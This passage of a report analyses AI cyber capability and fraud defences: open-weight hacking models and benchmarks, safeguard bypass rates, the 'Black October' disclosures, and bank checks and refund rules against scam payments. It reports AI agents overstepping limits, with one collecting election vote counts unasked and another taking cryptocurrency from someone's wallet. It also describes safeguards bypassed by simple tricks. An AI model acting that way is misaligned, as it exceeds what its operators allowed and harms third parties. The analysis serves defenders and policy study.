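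One experiment, reported in Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, did include an active defender. When this automated defender closed ports (the numbered entry points through which computers accept connections) and changed network rules during an attack, the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up. In several set-ups modelled on military networks, no attack succeeded. Alias Robotics develops this kind of software, so it has an interest in the result, and the wide range suggests that the details of the network matter a great deal. A test of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy against a defender like this would be very useful.

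Closing ports during an attack is easier in an experiment than in a hospital. Martin reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses only a little time if an agent crashes a server, but a hospital may have to stop an operation if its agent disconnects the wrong one. A hospital could begin by letting the agent isolate office computers on its own at any hour, while requiring it to phone a person before it changes anything that patients depend on.

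## What happened when a strong hacking model was released openly

Toner's adaptation buffer had a real test in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected defenders instead of selling it (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). On 28 August the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which is nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building some kinds of exploit. Defenders therefore had 143 days to prepare.

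### A two-week delay

Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. In *GLM-5.3*, Cornelißen (2026) writes that the company said the model had become better at finding flaws than planned and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had trained the model on hacking exercises, so the improvement was at least partly intended.

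During the delay, selected security partners could use the model. Z.ai also planned to reserve its most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, according to the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen. But Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were published. The two-week delay was about a tenth of the 143 days.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment of the model on 17 September, followed by Anthropic on 29 September and Japan's AI Safety Institute on 30 October. Defenders could learn from these assessments what to expect, but all three came too late to affect whether Z.ai released the model.

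Few people can run GLM-5.3 at home, since even the smallest version takes up 217 GB. But a criminal can rent a large enough computer, or pay one of the companies that host the model.

### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos

CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, note in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The Japanese institute found that its ability to build exploits had more than doubled since the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's own results show a similar jump:

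| Test | GLM-5.2 (June) | GLM-5.3 (August) | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | – |
| ExploitBench, progress towards an exploit | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

The table compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the stronger successor to April's Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, where it built working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference of six could easily be chance.

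GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 12% of those attempts, yet Z.ai reports a score of 54.4% on the same benchmark. The score is far higher than the model's chance of a successful attack because ExploitBench gives credit for each of the several steps in building an exploit. A model that got halfway on every task would score 50% without building a working exploit. Z.ai also credited each of the 41 tasks with everything the model achieved across three revisions, according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*.

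GLM-5.3's narrow win over Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym also needs some caution, because the software flaws the test uses are already public and a model may have seen the affected code in training. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular checked for this by planting flaws in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 reconstructed code from memory, which contributed to its answer. Noticing that a familiar program has changed is much easier than finding a flaw that has always been there. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memory may inflate all the models' scores.

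Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages that depended on one another. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded so far for an open-weight model.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by giving an open model and many closed models the same tests, finding the closed model that did about equally well, and counting the months between the two release dates. AISI did this with GLM-5.2. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

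AISI's range of "four to seven months" comes from two kinds of test, short tasks and simulated networks. AISI treats the longer figure, which comes from the simulated networks, as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls partway through a network lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long job.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model matched Opus 4.6 on hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and found that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months.

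| Open-weight model | Measure | Closed model or period it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated networks | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Nearly 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's hacking tests | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Working exploits on ExploitBench | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Nearly 5 months |

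The last two rows seem to conflict, because Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview six or seven months before GLM-5.3 came out. Most likely, GLM-5.3 is unusually good at the skill that made Mythos Preview famous but further behind at hacking in general. Its modest result on Irregular's long attacks fits this explanation.

Every estimate of the lag is also coarse, because models are released months apart. Suppose an open model released in June is better than a closed model from the previous November but worse than one from February. Its lag is between four and seven months, and more testing of the same models won't narrow that range.

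AISI's estimate left open whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's big jump. One has now matched it at building browser exploits, in less than five months. Defenders should probably not count on having more time after the next jump.

Defenders may well have less time to prepare than the full lag, because the lag starts when a closed model comes out and they may not be able to use it until later. A member of Project Glasswing had nearly all of the 143 days to prepare with the model, while a small software company that was never invited had only public warnings and weaker models.

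### The disclosures of "Black October"

Eight weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, a run of serious security announcements led some experts to call the month "Black October". The name covers very different events, from disclosures, where somebody announces a flaw, often along with a fix, to attacks, where somebody uses a flaw against a victim.

In the best-known case, researchers using AI found two flaws in PHP that had been there for about a decade. An estimated 70% of websites run on PHP. On 21 October CISA said it had not seen anyone exploit the flaws. Five days later it added them to its catalogue of exploited flaws and gave federal agencies three days, until 29 October, to fix them (Lake, 2026, *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*). The default deadline is two weeks.

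Other incidents that month involved no criminals. A Claude model that Anthropic was using for a statistics project collected vote counts from a public website run by the state of Georgia, without anyone asking it to. An OpenAI research agent took cryptocurrency from someone else's wallet to pay for a coding task, though the coins came from a test network and were worth very little. These incidents are good reasons to worry about how companies supervise their agents, but they aren't evidence about open weights.

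Attackers exploited more flaws per month in 2026 than in 2025, though the increase was much smaller than disclosures might suggest. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January and 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in those eight months, which would be about one in 290 even if every month had had as few disclosures as January. The average was 17.6 exploited flaws a month, up from 10.6 in 2025, when the total for the year was 127.

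Google attributed the rise to attackers quickly turning the most dangerous flaws into working attacks, not to large numbers of zero-days. Chmura had predicted in April that attackers would exploit known, unpatched flaws more often, so the forecast has held up well so far.

GLM-5.3 can't explain that rise, because its weights were public for only the last four days of the period. Any effect of the release would appear as a further increase from September onwards. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that disclosures passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. But the number of disclosures reflects how hard people are looking for flaws as much as it reflects the level of danger.

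### Tracing an attack to an open-weight model

The strongest official evidence of a link between open models and attacks is the NCSC's statement that AI-assisted attacks have risen markedly since September, partly because capable open models are cheap. The timing is consistent with attackers using GLM-5.3, but also with their studying the many new software fixes. The NCSC described a general trend and did not link particular break-ins to particular models.

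It is hard to tell which model was used in individual attacks. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That attack happened before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. "Open-source agent" may also refer only to the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, which can send requests to a closed model on a company's servers. Lake describes a hacker who used ARTEX, an AI tool for testing security, from late September to early October, but the model can't be identified from the tool's name in that case either.

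At the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals because it suspected hackers had stolen billions. Criminals were robbing such exchanges long before language models could help, so even a theft of that size is poor evidence about AI.

Developers can trace misuse only of the models they host, so published cases will tend to make hosted models look more dangerous than open ones, even if criminals use both equally. Better evidence could come from servers that police seize, which might contain the model and its instructions, or from hosting companies that keep logs and are willing to search them.

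For now, a lack of attacks traced to GLM-5.3 is only weak evidence that there were none. It is stronger evidence against a catastrophe, because people would notice hospitals or power grids failing across a country whether or not they could identify the model.

### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

A few weeks before Black October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". In Lambert's view, security incidents were already increasing and would have increased faster. Lambert's main evidence was GLM-5.3, a model of similar ability that had been public for over a month without much visible change.

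On 30 October Lambert (2026) returned to the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Lambert still largely stood by it, though nervously, and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry handles software. The essay also gives examples of warnings that Lambert considers exaggerated. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe", which is hard to disprove because it gives no date or amount of damage.

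Lambert is right that a working exploit is only one part of an attack. In the Firefox experiment, for example, a criminal would still have had to get people to visit the malicious page. The need for such steps probably explains some of the gap between what GLM-5.3 can do in a test and the harm anyone has seen it cause.

The argument about April is much weaker. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, the defenders in Project Glasswing had been searching for flaws for months. In July Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in one monthly update, a record. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch what Mythos had found. If September was fairly calm, that may be because of the delay that Lambert considers unnecessary. An open release in April would have given attackers the model before any of this work was done.

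Researchers could test part of this by running GLM-5.3 against the April and August versions of the same programs. If it built 40 working exploits for the April versions and 10 for the August ones, the repairs made in between would have blocked three-quarters of the exploits for people who had installed the updates. The result would be a bit unreliable, since GLM-5.3's training data may have included some of those repairs.

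The PHP flaws offer a cleaner test. GLM-5.3's weights have not changed since August, so it cannot have memorised a fix that came out in October. Anyone with the hardware can disconnect it from the internet, give it the old code and see whether it finds the two flaws. If it does, then for nearly eight weeks anyone with a downloaded copy could have found a way into a large share of the world's websites, and defenders found the flaws first partly by luck. If it fails after a serious effort, the buffer for those flaws had not yet closed.

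Lambert's broader claim will take longer to settle. It would help to compare a year of figures on ransom payments, insurance claims and hospital closures with the trend before August 2026, and to agree in advance how much damage still counts as fine. Lambert admits the first essay should have made that threshold clearer.

### How much the weak safeguards matter

Fasano and colleagues reach a more worrying conclusion than Lambert about the same model. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards on. They conclude that the weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, and add that defenders can use the model too.

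Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, but the finding is plausible. Irregular encountered no refusals in its tests, and the companies hosting GLM-5.3 did nothing to stop the Firefox experiment. It is less clear whether better safeguards would have helped much. A competent group can train refusals away, so better safeguards would mostly have hindered people who rent the model from a hosting company and can't alter it. There may be many such people, given the hardware the model needs, so the safeguards are worth having. But the hosting companies could screen those users without waiting for Z.ai to improve the model.

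The claim is also about capability, which doesn't by itself establish harm. Researchers could test the link by having teams of moderately skilled people attack the same simulated network against active defenders. Some teams would have GLM-5.3, some a hosted model with its safeguards on, and some only conventional tools. If the GLM-5.3 teams got in far more often, Anthropic's conclusion would look strong. If the defenders caught all the teams at about the same rate, the safeguards would matter less than the state of the network.

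### Whether defenders should get the strongest models sooner

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks the larger mistake was keeping Mythos from defenders. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* appeared soon after GLM-5.2 came out in June, two months before its stronger successor. It argues that a criminal who hacks with a hosted model leaves records with the hosting company that may later expose the methods and targets. If each campaign carries a 5% risk of exposure, someone who runs 20 has a 64% chance of getting caught at least once. Using a private copy of an open-weight model removes that risk.

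Saxe therefore thinks that restricting hosted models does little to stop attackers who have a private alternative and denies defenders the best tools. Saxe would rather give security teams and their suppliers wide access to strong models, even if some attackers get access too. A commentary in Lawfare similarly calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an unwinnable battle and argues that governments should concentrate on tightening security.

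Hugging Face had to fall back on GLM-5.2 during its own investigation, which supports Saxe's argument. But vetted organisations could still use Mythos despite the restrictions, and outsiders benefited from the repairs they made with it. Companies outside the programme could also use Fable 5, at least while Anthropic was offering it. Baptista and Chen describe it as the same model with its hacking safeguards in place. In June the best open-weight model was still well behind Mythos, so attackers' access to GLM-5.2 was a weak reason to give more people access to a stronger model.

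The case for wider access grew stronger in August, when attackers could download a model close to Mythos Preview. After that, withholding Mythos Preview from a hospital's security supplier protected very little. Newer models such as Mythos 5 were still well ahead of what attackers could download, so the argument for restricting them remained.

More access would not have fixed the Linux run's shortage of people to review patches, and a better model for finding flaws would have made the queue longer. Saxe's proposal would help most with work held up by the lack of a model, such as investigating a break-in overnight when a company has nobody on duty.

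A fair test of Saxe's view would give the model to a random half of the organisations that applied for access, and to the rest three months later. If the first group fixed flaws sooner and stopped more intrusions in those three months, the delay left the second group less secure. Comparing Glasswing's members with everyone else would not show whether Saxe is right, because large technology companies were better defended to begin with. The developer could also count the new accounts it caught misusing the model, since misuse is the risk that Saxe is willing to accept.

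## Checks that stop or recover a scam payment

After the fraudster called in her son's voice, the retired teacher logged in to her bank with her own password and sent the £4,000 herself, which makes this authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The fraudster did not need to exploit any software flaw. The money still had to pass through her bank and at least one other account before the fraudster could spend it, so the banks had several chances to stop it.

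### From the first message to the cash

A scammer can use a language model to find targets, for instance by searching thousands of public posts for parents whose children are travelling. The model can then write the first message and keep up conversations with hundreds of people for days. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, says in City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* that AI has made it easier to polish messages, send them in bulk and impersonate celebrities or relatives. Two-thirds of UK cases in 2025 began online, but these accounted for only a little over 30% of the money lost.

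A model is much less useful to a scammer once the victim agrees to pay. Scammers avoid receiving the money in their own names, so they need a mule account, held by someone else. Some mules knowingly rent out their accounts, while others think they are processing payments for an employer. A model can write the fake job advert, but a bank still has to accept the mule as a customer, and the victim's bank has to carry out the transfer. The money then often passes through a second mule account before somebody withdraws it as cash or buys cryptocurrency.

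An open-weight model therefore makes persuasion cheaper but leaves most of the banking costs in place, as in the earlier worked example, where a defence had to remove 38.5% of the scammer's takings to make the scam unprofitable.

### What the sending bank can check

When the teacher enters the account details, her bank can ask the receiving bank whether the name she typed belongs to that account. The receiving bank can reply that the name matches, closely matches or doesn't match. The UK calls this check Confirmation of Payee, and the EU calls it Verification of Payee. It works well when a fraudster changes the account number on a builder's invoice, because the builder's name won't match the new account. The UK check now covers about 99% of transfers over Faster Payments, the country's near-instant payment system, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies*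 (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned.

The name check is much less effective when the victim expects to pay a stranger. The caller can give her the mule's real name and say that it belongs to the lawyer's assistant, or warn her that the name won't match and tell her to pay anyway. A perfect match shows only who owns the account, and the owner may be a mule.

Banks also use software to give each payment a risk score. A large payment to a new recipient scores higher than a monthly rent payment. The score may rise further if the payment would empty the account, if the customer is on a call at the time, or if the receiving account has had suspicious activity. Some banks buy signals from companies that analyse how customers use their devices. These signals can be weak in an APP scam, because the person making the payment is the real customer on her own phone.

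One large bank told Frontier that it detected 53% of scam money before payment in 2025, up from about 37% in 2021. Banks seem to do better against unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal uses someone's card or login without permission. Payment Expert (2026) reports that UK banks stopped £1.68 billion of attempted fraud in 2025, or 70p in every pound. The 70p figure fits only unauthorised fraud, where £703.4 million got through. Including losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud would lower it to 57p.

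### Why most flagged payments are legitimate

Suppose that 100 of every million payments are scams, and that a detector catches 80% of the scams but wrongly flags one legitimate payment in 200 (a false positive rate of 0.5%). For every million payments, it will flag 80 scams and about 5,000 legitimate payments. Only about one flagged payment in 64 is a scam, even though the detector classifies about 99.5% of payments correctly.

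The assumed scam rate is realistic. Frontier counted 122 scam payments per million Faster Payments in 2023 and 90 in the year from October 2024. The detector's two error rates are invented. Real ones are hard to find because banks gave Frontier no comparable figures on false positives or on how many legitimate payments they delayed.

| Invented case, per million payments | Legitimate payments flagged | Scams flagged | Share of flags that are scams |
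|---|---|---|---|
| The detector above | 5,000 | 80 | 1.6% |
| False positive rate cut to 0.1% | 1,000 | 80 | 7.4% |
| Original detector, used only on 50,000 payments to new recipients, which include 95 of the scams | 250 | 76 | 23% |
| Original detector, ten times as many scams | 4,995 | 800 | 14% |

Checking only payments to new recipients helps more than cutting the detector's false alarm rate to a fifth, and it misses only four more scams. If cheap models led to ten times as many scam payments, a larger share of the detector's flags would be correct, but it would miss 200 scams instead of 20.

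Frontier's figures imply that people and businesses make nearly 390 million Faster Payments a month. The original detector would flag about two million of them. If banks spent ten minutes checking each one, they would need more than 2,000 full-time staff for the job.

That effort is much easier to justify for large payments. The average scam payment in Frontier's data was £749, so if staff stopped every scam the detector flagged, they would save about £12 per flag. If every payment were for £50, they would save 79p per flag, less than the cost of a phone call. One bank described its ability to prevent small purchase scams, in which the goods never arrive, as "almost non-existent".

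A customer who makes 20 payments a month would get a false alarm about once every ten months. That is tolerable if the customer only has to answer a question on a screen, but much less so if the bank delays the deposit on a house. A company paying 200 staff would have one legitimate wage payment flagged every payday on average. Frontier found particular concern about delays to business payments for this reason. After several false alarms, a customer also has a fairly good reason to ignore the next warning.

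### Warnings, delays and limits

A bank usually responds to a suspicious payment by warning the customer. But a scammer may already have told her that the bank would try to interfere, and after weeks of conversation she may trust the scammer more than the bank. Banks told Frontier that talking to the customer often works best, but it could take several calls, some lasting hours, and some customers still insisted on paying.

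One bank's app shows customers whether the bank is really calling them at that moment, which is more useful than a general warning. After the bank introduced this display along with new detection rules in 2024, reports of scammers impersonating it fell by more than 70%. The result is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and impersonation scams were falling across the market. Showing the display to a random half of customers for three months would have separated its effect from the general trend.

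Another bank sent its investigators roughly three times as many alerts each week, and the value of the fraud it prevented nearly tripled. The additional alerts were about as useful as the earlier ones, which suggests that the bank had been reviewing too few payments.

Delays give the customer time to talk to somebody else. Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days while they investigate. If the teacher has a 30% chance each day of speaking to someone who recognises the scam, she has a 76% chance of doing so within four days. A model makes it easier for the scammer to keep reassuring her, but it doesn't prevent other people, such as her son, from contacting her.

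Banks have far less time to check instant euro transfers, which must arrive within ten seconds. Under the EU's agreed new rules, a bank can use the data it already has to decide whether to carry out a suspicious instant transfer, without first contacting the customer.

Transfer limits reduce how much a scammer can take at once, but the scammer can ask for several smaller payments. Suppose a £4,000 payment has a 30% chance of being stopped, while each £1,000 payment has a 5% chance. The scammer gets the full amount 70% of the time with one payment and 81% with four. A daily limit works better than a limit on each payment because it caps the day's total however the money is split. Some banks told Frontier that scammers had begun asking for smaller payments after banks tightened their checks on large ones. In July 2025, the average scam claim involved two payments, up from a long-run average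 of 1.7.

Scammers can also persuade victims to raise their limits. Under the new EU rules, a limit raised remotely will take effect after four hours by default. Customers can turn this delay off, but that also takes four hours, so a scammer can't talk someone through both steps in a single call.

### Closing mule accounts and getting money back

The receiving bank can look for suspicious patterns that the sending bank can't see. An account that normally receives wages might get £4,000 from a stranger and pass it on within minutes. Other accounts may share a phone or an address with a known mule. The bank can freeze the money while it investigates, or refuse to open the account.

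Closing mule accounts sooner raises the amount scammers spend on accounts per payment, a cost that a language model barely affects. If an account costs a scammer £500 and receives ten scam payments before the bank closes it, the account adds £50 to the cost of each payment. If the bank closes it after two payments, the account adds £250 to each, or a third of the average scam payment.

Among the banks in Frontier's sample, the worst received 25 to 40 times as much scam money in 2023 as the best, relative to the total value of their incoming payments. Scammers probably sought out banks with weaker checks. After the UK made receiving banks pay half the cost of refunds, these rates fell by 52% to 94% at the five banks where they had been highest. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, because banks with unusually high rates over nine months tend to have more ordinary rates later. But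 the declines were so large that the banks probably also improved their controls.

When a bank closes a scammer's account, the scammer can often use one at another bank. A smaller bank told Frontier that this happened endlessly. Banks still share little information in real time, partly because sharing is of little use until most banks take part, and attempts to make it compulsory have stalled. Freezing accounts also harms innocent people. One consumer organisation gave the example of a client with very limited mobility who relied heavily on online banking.

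After the teacher reports the scam, her bank has two hours to notify the receiving bank. In the example, the fraudster moved the money within an hour, so even an immediate report might be too late unless the banks can trace it to the next account. In the first year of the UK refund rules, receiving banks returned at least some money in 28% of cases, and the total they returned was equal to 16% of the value of claims.

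Recovering 16% of the money is much less than the 38.5% cut in takings in the earlier example, so banks would still have to stop more payments or make mule accounts more expensive.

### Which firms have to pay

Making banks pay for scams gives them a reason to invest in these checks. The UK has gone furthest in requiring this. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of APP scams within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five business days. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The sending firm may deduct up to £100 from the refund, and it can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by disregarding a clear warning. Neither exception applies if the customer's vulnerability played a significant part in the scam. The rules don't cover international transfers or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

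Under EU law, a scam victim's right to a refund depends heavily on whether the victim or the thief made the payment. In October 2026 the EU's top court, the Court of Justice, considered the case of a Polish woman who entered her bank details on a fake website, after which a thief took about €700. The court's *Payment services* (2026) explains that a bank must refund such an unauthorised payment at once, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent, although it can try to recover the money from her later. If the thief had persuaded her to make the transfer herself, she wouldn't have had this protection.

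A new Payment Services Regulation would narrow the gap. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the EU's governments, approved it on 29 October by 27 votes to none. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a committee of the European Parliament backed it on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December. Most of its rules would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably in late 2028.

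The agreed text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), guarantees a refund only when the scammer impersonated the customer's own bank, and the bank can still refuse if the customer was grossly negligent. The teacher's caller pretended to be her son, so this rule wouldn't help her. Another article might, because it requires a bank to suspend a payment when it has objective reasons to suspect fraud. If the bank fails to do so, the customer doesn't bear the loss, and it is up to the bank to prove that it complied. This article could protect more people than the guaranteed refund, depending on what courts accept as objective reasons to suspect fraud.

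The new regulation is less generous than the October ruling in one respect, because it lets a bank delay refunding an unauthorised payment for up to 15 business days if the bank has good reason to suspect gross negligence. The Polish customer might have had to wait for a refund under this rule.

Banks in the euro area have had to check payee names since October 2025. The Bank of Portugal's service checked 404 million payments in the first year, but that figure does not measure how many scams the checks prevented. The new regulation would extend the check to all credit transfers 27 months after it enters into force.

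Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers phishing in which a scammer obtains someone's login details and takes their money. If the bank neglected one of its listed duties, it bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but a phone company failed in its duty to block scam texts, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

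The framework doesn't cover people who make the payment themselves, but the police may be able to stop them. Since July 2025, Singapore's police have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone who is about to pay a scammer and won't listen to warnings. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times. This gives relatives much more time to help than a four-day hold does, but it overrides an adult's decision about their own money.

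Australia's Scams Prevention Framework became law in February 2025. Once the government designates an industry, companies in it must take reasonable steps against scams or face large fines. The government planned to start with banks, phone companies and digital platforms. Victims can seek compensation from a company that broke its duties, but they have no automatic right to a refund.

| Rules | Would the teacher get her £4,000 back? | Legal position |
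|---|---|---|
| UK | Usually, minus up to £100 | In force since October 2024 |
| EU, current | Not as a general right | Euro-area name checks since October 2025 |
| EU, agreed regulation | If her bank had good reason to suspect fraud and failed to suspend the payment | Final vote due 14 December 2026 |
| Singapore | No | Framework since December 2024, police power since July 2025 |
| Australia | Possibly, if a company broke its duties | Law passed in February 2025, duties apply by industry |

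British banks want technology companies to bear more of the responsibility. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) calls for tougher duties on the largest online platforms, where much of the fraud begins. The banks have a financial interest in this, but their argument is reasonable, since a platform can remove a fake advert before anyone reaches the payment screen. Under the EU's political deal of November 2025, a platform that leaves up fraudulent content after being notified may have to repay the bank that refunded the victim, according to TechRepublic's *EU Reaches Landmark Deal to Curb Online Payment Fraud*.

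### Whether losses have fallen

Two sets of UK figures seem to contradict each other. UK Finance reported that losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. Frontier found that losses over Faster Payments fell by 21%, or about £73 million a year, after the refund rules began.

Most of the difference between the UK Finance and Frontier figures comes from how they date a scam. If someone pays into a fake investment fund in March 2024, realises it was a scam in September 2025 and gets a decision from the bank that October, UK Finance counts the loss in 2025. Frontier dates scams by when the victim paid, which is the better way to judge a rule that began in October 2024. To compare periods fairly, Frontier included only losses reported within six months of the payment, so it missed many investment scams.

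| Faster Payments scams | April–December 2023 | October 2024–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Scam payments per million payments | 122 | 90 |
| Amount lost per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Average scam payment | £779 | £749 |

The improvement may not have lasted. Scam payments rose again from April 2025 and reached 44,600 in June, above their 2023 peak. Most of the increase came from purchase scams involving small sums, though some of it may be due to scammers splitting payments. In UK Finance's figures, claims for scams other than investment fraud were 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than two years earlier. Slow reporting explains less of this increase than it would for investment fraud, because victims of most other scams find out sooner.

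Frontier's data may also undercount losses in the last few months. Banks supplied the data in December 2025, so victims who paid in September had only about three months to report the scam by then. Unless Frontier corrected for this, the data somewhat overstates the fall in losses.

It's hard to tell how much the refund rules contributed to any fall in losses. In *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, the Payment Systems Regulator attributes a reduction of nearly 35,000 scams a year to its policy. But the power to hold payments for longer began three weeks after the refund rules, and name checks had spread to many more firms over the previous two years. Some scammers may also have moved to payments that the rules don't cover. On the other hand, losses might have risen without the rules as AI tools improved, in which case a comparison with 2023 would understate the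 rules' benefit.

The figures don't record which scammers used AI, so they can't show how well the checks work against AI-assisted scams in particular. A bank could learn more by comparing cases in which victims saved their messages. If AI-written scams got past the same checks more often than other scams of the same type and value, the bank would know it had to adapt.

The evidence from elsewhere is weaker still. Police figures show that scam losses in Singapore fell by about 13% year on year in the first half of 2025, before the police gained their power to restrict accounts. Reported scam losses in Australia fell by about a quarter in 2024, before Parliament passed its framework. Losses can therefore fall without compulsory refunds, though both countries were already taking other measures against scams.

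The UK rules have more clearly helped victims get their money back. Banks refunded 54% of APP losses in the 18 months before the rules and 65% between January and September 2025. At firms that had not joined the earlier voluntary refund scheme, the rate rose from 16% to 35%. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a much higher overall figure of 88%, or £316 million, for the 18 months to March 2026. That figure leaves out claims that banks reject entirely, for example because they concern a dispute with a builder or a payment that the rules don't cover. The 88% therefore describes refunds on claims that banks accept, and the 65% is a better guide to what scam victims as a group get back.

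### Do refunds make customers careless?

People who expect a refund have less reason to check whom they are paying. One bank told Frontier that customers would no longer bother to check a stranger selling expensive trainers on Facebook Marketplace because the bank would pay if anything went wrong.

This seems unlikely to have happened on a large scale so far. In a January 2025 survey for the regulator, only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and about half of recent victims had not tried to get their money back. Customers who made repeat claims accounted for a growing share of cases, but that share was already rising before October 2024 and didn't rise any faster afterwards. Being scammed is also unpleasant even with a refund. In the same survey, 49% of victims said they trusted other people less, and only 15% reported no long-term effect.

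The regulator points out that banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care. This is weak evidence of how careful customers were, because the rules allow such a rejection only for gross negligence. Someone who buys trainers from a stranger without checking the seller is careless but probably not grossly negligent, so the bank would still have to refund them. There are also no comparable rejection figures from before the rules.

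Some evidence suggests that refunds may make people less careful. Among scam victims, 53% of those who had received a refund were confident of getting one if they were scammed again, compared with 30% of those who had not. Purchase scams, where bankers most expect carelessness, have risen by more than 10% since the rules began. But that rise could also be because people shop online more or because scammers have turned to smaller payments that banks rarely question.

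Some people may invent a scam to claim a refund. At the 18 firms that supplied data, suspected cases rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter. The whole increase came from medium-sized and large firms outside the earlier voluntary scheme, which had previously refunded much less. Banks rejected only 0.2% of claims as invented, but they admit that invented claims are hard to detect.

Some banks apply the optional £100 deduction and others don't, so researchers could test whether refunds make customers careless by comparing how often each group's customers fall for small purchase scams, before and after October 2024. If such scams rose much faster at the banks that refund the full amount, the bankers' worry would look justified, and a compulsory deduction might make sense. The results would be useful to the regulator, which planned to begin a formal consultation on the scheme in December 2026,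 according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

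## Checking who is real when faces and voices can be copied

Before the teacher sent her £4,000, a bank had decided that the person opening the mule account was who they claimed to be, and the teacher had decided that the caller was her son. The bank may have been right, since some mules use their own names.

Copied faces and voices make it harder for both organisations and individuals to check who someone is. An organisation has to identify strangers when they open an account or lose access to one, but it can set rules and measure its mistakes. Someone who answers the phone has to decide within minutes whether the caller is genuine, usually from the voice alone.

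### The Arup video call

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. It invited him to a video call about confidential transactions. He was suspicious at first, according to Fortune (2024), but on the call he saw several people he recognised, all of whom were fake. He then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million).

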